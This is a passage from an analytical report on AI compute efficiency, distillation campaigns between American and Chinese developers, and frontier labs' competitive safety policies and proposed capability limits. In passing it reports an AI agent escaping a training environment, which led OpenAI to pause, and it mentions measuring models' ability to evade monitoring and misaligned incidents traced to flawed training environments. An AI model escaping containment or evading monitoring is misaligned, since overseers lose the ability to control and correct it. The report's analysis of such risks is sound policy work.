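The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability, by contrast, keeps falling. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. For recent models, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that a developer needs about a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. Training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that rate held for three years, reaching the same capability would take about 10²³ FLOP, or about $160,000 of chip time.

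Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 appears to have nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the training compute. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, was trained with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 148.2 on the ECI. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, was trained with about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and scored 150.0.

That is too fast for ordinary efficiency gains to explain. At a sixfold yearly rate, an elevenfold saving takes

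ln 11.4 / ln 6 ≈ 1.36 years

or 16 months. Epoch AI labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. If it is too high by a factor of 2.2, the average error of Epoch AI's method for inferring compute from scores, the saving shrinks to about fivefold, which would still take 11 months. Kimi K2.5's shortfall of 1.8 points is worth only about six weeks of progress at the frontier.

Another pair of models in the same data suggests where the rest comes from. In July 2025, 16 days after Grok 4 came out, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored 145.8 to Grok 4's 147.4, with about a hundredth of the estimated compute. Algorithms can't have improved a hundredfold in 16 days, so most of the difference must lie in how the two companies trained their models or in the estimates themselves. xAI may have used a lot of compute for a small gain. The estimates may not all count reinforcement learning in the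 same way. Followers may have trained more heavily towards public benchmarks, and they can also learn from a leader's outputs. Comparing a follower that used little compute with a leader that used a lot therefore exaggerates how quickly the compute needed for frontier AI is falling.

Kaplan's disclosure is better evidence because it concerns a leading developer. Some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok 3, which was released in February 2025. Kaplan concludes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capabilities. BackslashN considers this bad news for international agreements that would limit AI by monitoring large computing clusters, since unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous. That worry is reasonable when it concerns people who already have the algorithms, but an outsider would need far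 more than 10²⁶ FLOP to discover them.

### Whom efficiency helps

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs help the largest developers as well as small ones. In their model, performance depends on how much a developer invests in compute and how efficiently that money turns into performance. When efficiency improves, a given performance needs less investment, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given investment also buys more performance, including for the developer that invests most (the performance effect).

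Suppose a leader invests $1 billion and a follower invests $100 million, and efficiency improves sixfold a year for both. After a year, the follower's investment buys what $600 million used to buy, and the leader's buys what $6 billion used to buy. The follower reaches the leader's original level after about 15 months, but it can't overtake the leader through efficiency gains alone, because the leader gains equally and keeps its tenfold advantage.

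Pilz and colleagues also describe factors that widen or narrow the gap between leaders and followers. Leaders widen it by increasing their investment faster than others and keeping their best algorithms secret. A leader that publishes a model's weights narrows it, because everyone else can skip the cost of training. Followers also catch up on tasks where, beyond a certain level of performance, a better model is no more useful.

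The record since 2023 fits the access effect well. Ten developers reached GPT-5's score within a year of its release, faster than the model predicts. With a sixfold yearly gain and a fixed budget, a developer with an eleventh of the leader's compute should lag by 16 months, or by ten if it also triples its compute every year. Kimi K2.5 came close in less than six months. Pilz and colleagues assumed that developers have only the capabilities they can train for themselves, but the speed of the followers suggests that capabilities also spread in other ways.

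The performance effect is also visible in Moonshot's models, which have reached old frontiers but not the current one. When Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5, OpenAI had already released GPT-5.2 Pro, which was six points ahead of Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 were also five to eight points behind the leader. The three companies that have held the top score since GPT-4's release (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are also the three with the most chips at the end of 2025. Part of this correlation may exist because a company with the best model finds it easier to raise money for chips. Anthropic led the index in September 2024, though at the end of that year it had about half as many chips as OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

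Limits on how well a task can be done matter most for the leading developers' income. Once several cheap models can do a routine job well enough, a better model earns nothing extra from that job, and its developer has to fund experiments with income from harder work.

The leaders can't outspend everyone else at the current rate for long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their capacity every year while the world's triples, they will have about 80% of the world's compute for AI within five years. From then on, their capacity could grow only about as fast as the chip industry's output, and to widen their lead they would have to find better algorithms and keep them secret.

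## Distillation and other ways capabilities spread

Ten developers matched GPT-5's score within a year, sooner than expected from the falling cost of training, so they probably got some of their capabilities from others. The most disputed way of doing this is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In experiments, distillation transfers reasoning skills cheaply if the model being trained is already good, but it transfers much less knowledge. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distilling their models on an enormous scale. Nobody outside those developers knows how much of their progress comes from distillation.

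### How distillation works

Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word fragment. An outsider can't do this with a closed model because, as *SODA* (2026) points out, customers receive only text. Followers therefore use a simpler procedure:

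1. They collect questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The teacher answers them, with its reasoning written out if possible.
3. They check the answers and throw out the wrong ones.
4. They fine-tune the student, which means training it further until it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's answers.
5. Many then add reinforcement learning. The student attempts new problems, a program or another model marks the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

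The filtering can be strict. *Imprinting* (2026) started with 16,364 science and mathematics questions and had each teacher write up to four answers to each one. It discarded any question that even one teacher never got right, and kept each teacher's first correct answer to the rest.

Fine-tuning on unfiltered answers has a ceiling. It minimises the quantity

−E[log q(y|x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

where p(y|x) is the teacher's probability of giving answer y to question x, and q(y|x) is the student's. H(p) is the randomness in the teacher's answers, which the student can't change. KL(p‖q) measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are identical. The perfect imitator therefore behaves exactly like its teacher, mistakes included.

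A student model trained only on its teacher's correct answers could learn to solve problems more reliably than the teacher does. If the teacher solves a problem half the time, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. To filter the answers, the developer must be able to recognise which are correct. This is easy for a mathematics exercise or a program with tests, but hard for a judgement about which experiment to run next.

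Reinforcement learning can take the student further still, because the student learns from its own attempts. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in reinforcement learning, and that another company's model can't generate them. A developer that used a rival's model for the earlier training therefore still has to pay for this expensive stage itself.

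### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 several open models trained on ChatGPT's answers seemed nearly as good as ChatGPT, and some people in the industry concluded that the leading companies would soon lose their advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million word fragments, mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

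The crowd workers were wrong. On tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators did no better than before the training, and sometimes worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style without its accuracy. For example, one imitator's comparison of two machine-learning methods was as neatly structured as ChatGPT's but completely incorrect.

Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. After training on about 6,000 invented questions and answers about facts in Wikipedia, a model came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks would require either a better base model or an imitation dataset nearly as large as the pretraining data.

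In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1 together with several smaller models distilled from it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's written reasoning, and used no reinforcement learning. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The same base model solved only 47% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead, so distillation worked better than reinforcement learning alone for a model of this size. The distilled version also reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks (*AraReasoner*, 2025).

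The result depended heavily on the student. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the same examples, solved only 29% of the problems.

Later in January 2025, *s1* (2025) showed that distillation can work with little data. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The original model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems, the fine-tuned model solved 17 with the help of a simple trick that made it think for longer, and Gemini solved 18. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes the improvement to reasoning ability already latent in the pretrained model. On that account, the examples taught the model to use mathematics it already knew.

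Besides better students, the new experiments had teachers that wrote out their reasoning, whereas ChatGPT in 2023 gave only finished answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect of including this reasoning when training a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On grade-school mathematics, the model scored 3% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. On harder competition problems, the gain was smaller, from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The leading companies now tend to show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Training on summaries helped the student less than training on the full text, but it still helped.

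More recent work suggests that a teacher model can be most useful when it marks the student's work. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, compared several ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters. On average over four mathematics competitions, the student scored 15.6% before training and its teacher, a larger Qwen model, scored 56.5%. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers raised the student's score to 17.3%, which closed 4% of the gap. In their own method, the teacher compares its answers with the student's, writes marking criteria, and marks the student's attempts against them. This raised the student's score to 45.9% and closed 74% of the gap.

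With GPT-5.2 as the teacher, the same student went from 24% to 65% on AIME 2024. It still reached 61% when GPT-5.2 wrote its grading criteria from the question alone. Most of the gain therefore came from practice graded against those criteria, and relatively little from copying the answers GPT-5.2 would have written.

The same training raised the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only from 35.7% to 36.5%. This fits what Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023. A student can learn methods from a modest number of examples, but a few thousand answers contain very few of the facts it lacks.

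Distillation can also fail. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small student models learn poorly from the reasoning of very strong teachers, so the strongest teacher isn't always the best. According to *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled students copied the length of their teachers' reasoning without learning which problems need long reasoning, and used about 2.4 times as much text per correct answer as before distillation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) advises developers to always check that the student performs better after distillation than before.

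Students may pick up their teachers' tendencies as well as their skills. In *Imprinting*, one teacher was inclined to accept harmful requests and another to avoid them. The students saw only correct answers to science and mathematics questions, with no harmful requests or refusals, yet this kind of training could shift their behaviour. A student might therefore inherit some of a careful teacher's caution, but Anthropic says its safeguards against misuse do not carry over to models distilled from Claude.

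### What American companies allege

Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's reply. In June the company told the US Senate that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million more, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* reports. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much higher figures:

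| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

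These are one company's allegations about use of its own service, and outsiders can't check them. The rows cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. The June figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June and overlaps with the September figure, so the two can't be added.

Others in America have made similar accusations. OpenAI told members of Congress in February that it had seen signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models, according to Defense One (2026). In April Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused mostly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns in a memorandum that named no companies. He added that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, as the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports.

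In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how they build models. According to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026), the agencies also said that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes its spending on distilled data.

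A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson called these accusations unfounded and credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if the US used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). At a private meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

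Both sides agree that distillation is common. In a review published by AsiaOne in November, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found many open descriptions of it. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but do not tell companies to distil American models. Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service.

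Lambert estimated from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected 150 to 400 billion word fragments, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thought this was enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect.

The September figures are much larger. At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion fragments. That would be 10% to 25% of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and at least 10,000 times as much as Gudibande and colleagues used. They had doubted whether anyone could or should collect so much. But the true number of training examples is probably much lower, because followers also used Claude to grade other models' answers and clean up existing data.

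Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to build training software and to help with research on model design. This differs from distillation because a developer can use a rival's model to speed up its own research without copying any of the model's answers.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* supports sanctions against the companies involved, but concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how central distillation is to any particular developer. *China Is Reverse-Engineering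 America's Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, also supports sanctions, but calls the amount of capability transferred "unclear and disputed".

Benchmark scores can't show how much distillation helped, because they don't show where a skill came from. Good pretraining, heavy reinforcement learning and copied answers can all lead to the same score. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American policy group, makes this point alongside a chart of the narrowing gap. Lambert says the benefit also varies a lot between skills. It can be very large if a developer has no training data of its own for a skill, but training on another model's answers sometimes makes a model worse for no obvious reason. He therefore doubts that anyone can express the effect of distillation as a number of months.

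The timing counts somewhat against the official's claim. On SCSP's chart, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The American agencies date the campaigns to "at least late 2024", but Alibaba was already within 5 points of the top by September 2024, so most of the narrowing came before the campaigns they describe. Chinese developers may still have copied answers earlier, since ChatGPT conversations were widely available on the web in 2023.

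The volume of alleged copying is also a poor guide to how capable a company's models are. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot over the same three months, yet in September Moonshot's best model scored slightly higher on the index than Alibaba's (157.3 against 156.4). This evidence is weak because it leaves out everything the two companies took from OpenAI and Google, and because some of the answers may have been used to train models released later.

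The evidence that distillation spreads cyber skills is mixed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 gained about 30 points on ExploitBench in two months without a new base model. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai ran a campaign to distil cyber skills from another American company's leading model, which would help explain the gain. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on simulated attacks in November, and as of September Anthropic had not observed any attempt to distil Mythos 5. Moonshot may therefore have developed these skills itself or got them from another company's model. Anthropic raises another possibility, that such skills can spread indirectly. In its unpublished experiments, distilling a model's general reasoning also improved dangerous skills that the copied answers barely mentioned.

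A proper test of distillation's effect would train two versions of the same base model with the same amount of computing power. One version would get a rival's answers and marks, the other would get only data the developer produced itself, and private tests would then measure the difference. Any of the accused companies could run this experiment, but they have little reason to publish the results. A bill that a House committee approved in April would require the US government to assess the role of distillation at each company, which could produce better evidence if the bill became law.

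Anthropic may have started a natural experiment by strengthening its safeguards against distillation. In October it said that early results showed distillers getting 90% to 99% less data, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If distillation is the main reason Chinese models keep up, those trained after the change should fall further behind, especially in coding and the use of software tools, which the distillation campaigns targeted, while developers that never distilled Claude should not.

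There is no sign of this so far. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November, while Kimi K3 had been 95 days behind in July. But Moonshot could have trained the newer model on answers it collected earlier, and other American models were still available to copy. Models released in the spring of 2027 will be more informative.

### Papers, open weights, people and theft

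Capabilities spread between developers long before the first accusations of distillation. The best historical study is by Ben Cottier, who in 2022 traced how large language models like GPT-3 spread. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020 but kept the weights private. Other companies built comparable models within about a year and a half. Two years after the paper, Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate replication of GPT-3 whose weights outside researchers could obtain.

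Cottier concluded that the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was computing power, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. The GPT-3 paper had described much of the method, but few organisations could carry it out. He also found that publicity about what GPT-3 could do was among the biggest factors speeding its spread. Selling a model shows rivals what is possible, even if the developer keeps its methods secret.

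Followers have become faster even though the leading companies now publish much less. Open-weight developers took two years to match GPT-3 and 14 months to match GPT-4, and Moonshot came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months. The leading companies' papers can't explain this acceleration, but the followers' own papers might. Chinese developers describe their methods in detail in papers that American companies can also read. Just Security cites an analysis which found that capabilities taken by a few Chinese companies reach others through those papers and through open-weight models.

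Open weights save a newcomer the whole cost of pretraining. Nearly all the distillation experiments described above began with a Qwen or Llama model. However, a company that starts from the best open-weight model is several months behind the closed frontier and has to catch up through its own training.

Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several rivals for its new laboratory, and by April 2026 it was back near the frontier. Meta also had computing power equivalent to about a million H100 chips, so it is impossible to tell how much the recruits contributed.

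Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete form of copying. The thief would have the model's full capability at once, perhaps before its developer released it, and the lag would fall to zero for a while. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with selected researchers. A year later US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The accusations about distillation campaigns concern a model's answers, not its weights.

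### Whether copying has ever produced a leader

Three companies have held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4 came out. All three do extensive research of their own, and none is known mainly for copying. Some companies accused of distillation have come close. DeepSeek's R1 was about 3 points behind the leader in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind in September 2026.

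US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks this will not change. "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," he said in September. Lambert considers "never" too strong. In 2024 Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet outperformed Opus, its largest model, and he attributes much of this to distillation from versions of Opus inside the company. But Anthropic owned Opus, could use versions of it that nobody else had, and had the chips to add its own training. Lambert thinks it unlikely, though possible, that a Chinese developer could do the same with an American company's released models.

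Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's alleged distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax moved very quickly, but it still had to wait for Anthropic to release the model before copying it. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers who distilled o1 warned in their paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

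Copiers can still weaken a careful leader's safety work, even if they never overtake the leader. Wildeford and Bearman point out that several companies decide whether to release a model based on how much danger it adds to what is already available. Once a copy without safeguards is available, almost any new model looks acceptable by that standard. If users prefer the more permissive copy, the leader also loses part of the reward for building safeguards.

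Of these channels, the movement of people seems the most likely to have produced a new leader. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after years of building its models, and by September 2024 their company was ahead of OpenAI on the index. This took them more than three years, billions of dollars and a great deal of new research.

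## How the leading developers behave towards one another

If having few developers at the frontier eased competitive pressure, the leading companies should be able to give up some of their lead for safety and agree on limits. Their conduct in 2025 and 2026 was mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both rewrote their safety policies so that some precautions depend on what rivals do. Both also held models back at some commercial cost. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that frontier developers accept common limits on capability, but the companies had not agreed on any by 5 December.

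### OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what the company must do before it releases a dangerous model. It covers severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, which OpenAI must halt until it has specified the safeguards.

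A section on "marginal risk" makes an exception. Another developer might build or release a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
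3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the risk for everybody, which limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. It says the third condition is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted OpenAI's statement that it "may adjust our requirements". The conditions follow in the next sentence of OpenAI's announcement.

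The conditions do restrict OpenAI, but they restrict it least when the rival is most careless. Once someone has published the weights of a dangerous model, another dangerous model adds little to the overall risk, so the first condition is easy to meet. The third only requires OpenAI to do better than the rival. A single rival is enough, even one months behind the frontier, as long as its model reaches the High threshold.

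Rivals' releases don't change the thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot take a model out of the High category. Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because before any major release its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether the safeguards are sufficient. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning but may redact or summarise it.

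### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one on 24 February 2026.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains why. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. This is very close to the selection argument. Anthropic says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen" but looks likely, so it is preparing for it. By its own account, Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise because of rivals it expected to face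 later.

The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans, which don't depend on what other developers do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. An appendix, in the policy since version 3.0, lists three situations in which competitors' conduct affects Anthropic's commitments. The first two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

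| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
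| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table doesn't cover a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the central case in the selection argument. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

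The number of developers matters because the second commitment applies only if every relevant competitor qualifies. If each competitor had an independent 90% chance of qualifying, the chance that all of them qualify would be 81% with two competitors, 66% with four and 48% with seven. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about its competitors, which may be hard to get. Anthropic itself withheld most of the key evidence in METR's assessment of its research to avoid helping other developers.

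The first commitment treats a lead as a limited amount of time to use, and it ends when the lead does. On public scores, OpenAI and Anthropic have led their nearest rivals by only about one and a half to four months. The appendix doesn't define how many months count as "significant", and if four are too few, this commitment might never apply.

### How far to believe the stated reasons

A company may cite competition to justify a choice it wanted to make anyway, so these explanations are weak evidence of what caused the changes. Anthropic, for example, may have revised its policy for reasons other than competition. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, thinks the old strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. The policy also calls its earlier lists of required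 controls "overly rigid".

OpenAI, too, made changes in the 2025 revision of its framework that it did not attribute to rivals. It moved the risk of AI persuasion from the framework to other policies and gave less priority to safety drills.

Anthropic's second commitment, however, is some evidence that competition was not only an excuse, because it obliges the company to delay once its rivals behave well. But the commitment has little effect if Anthropic never gets strong enough evidence that they do. A law that bound every frontier developer would be a better test. If Anthropic then restored its old commitment to pause, competition was probably the main reason for dropping it.

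Whatever their motives, both companies now have policies that let their safeguards depend on what rivals do, and both wrote these provisions when only a few developers were near the frontier. Having so few rivals was evidently not enough to make them commit to the same safeguards regardless of what others did.

### Delays and shared work

The companies have nevertheless accepted some delays that set them back against competitors. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment meant to isolate it. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

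OpenAI's pause is stronger evidence of slack than a late release, because a company can keep training its next model while it holds back a finished one. Anthropic was slightly ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index that month, so a developer can evidently stop for a while without being in front. But OpenAI had an immediate problem in its own systems, which any company would want to fix, and a pause after an accident doesn't show whether it would accept a similar delay to prevent one. Anthropic restricted its Mythos models because of what users might do with them, so this doubt applies less to those restrictions.

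Developers also work together through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes methods for testing dangerous capabilities. In one, novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack with or without access to a model, and testers measure how much the model helps. Shared methods spare each company from inventing its own tests and make results easier to compare. But they are weak evidence that rivals can restrain one another, because a company can use the same tests as everyone else without slowing down.

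Publishing internal figures is a larger concession. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to see how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers divide their computing power. Anthropic published its own figures and said it would expect them to change if developers coordinated on slowing the frontier, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has urged. In other words, the company said fairly directly that it would act differently if its rivals did too.

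### What OpenAI proposed and what Anthropic replied

OpenAI's leaders have discussed limits on the most powerful AI systems since at least 2023. That year Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, proposed special oversight for superintelligence. They warned against "applying similar standards to technology far below this bar", The Decoder reported. In September 2026 Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In November Jakub Pachocki, the current chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

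On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made the fullest proposal, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for developers to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

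Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to say the same. They support common rules because they think cautious developers would otherwise fall behind. They would keep competition, which they credit with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power, and they consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

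As Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one didn't. Downes (2026) concluded in a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal amounts to no limits at all. That is too dismissive of the principle that safeguards must come first, but a developer could endorse the proposal in its present form without changing any of its plans.

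OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure, which expresses pretraining loss on a different scale. Mowshowitz thought it a good candidate for one of several measures. Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. But he gave three reasons why loss alone would make a poor limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out these reasons and his figures.

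Loss doesn't capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scored 142.5. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could cheat, with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. His third is that limiting pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, or practice tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI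 speeds up AI research.

These objections concern the choice of measure, and Kaplan accepts the aim of pacing AI development. But agreeing on a measure could take longer than the developers have. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that loss on a set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A limit set 0.03 below the best model's loss would take developers 16 months to reach at the old pace and about ten weeks at the new one.

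A common limit would also need a common test. Rivals can't test their models on OpenAI's code without seeing it, so the companies would have to find text that they could all test on and that none of them had trained on.

### Checking that a rival has slowed down

An alternative is to limit what developers do with their chips. In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that each company keep a database of all its computing work, with the chip-hours each job used, and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under an agreement, and serving customers takes 51%. Companies could keep earning money from their chips while they slowed down, so joining would cost them less than an agreement that switched the chips off.

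Dean and Larsen think this basic method would fail to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to disguise their research as something else. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then by using additional checks.

Greenblatt's model of research speed suggests how much such an agreement would slow progress. If researchers' work stayed the same and research compute fell from 66% to 20% of a company's total, software progress would continue at

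(20/66)^0.45 ≈ 58%

of its former speed. A large cut in computing power would thus produce a moderate slowdown, similar to that of Yudkowsky's careful project.

### Whether an agreement would survive the followers

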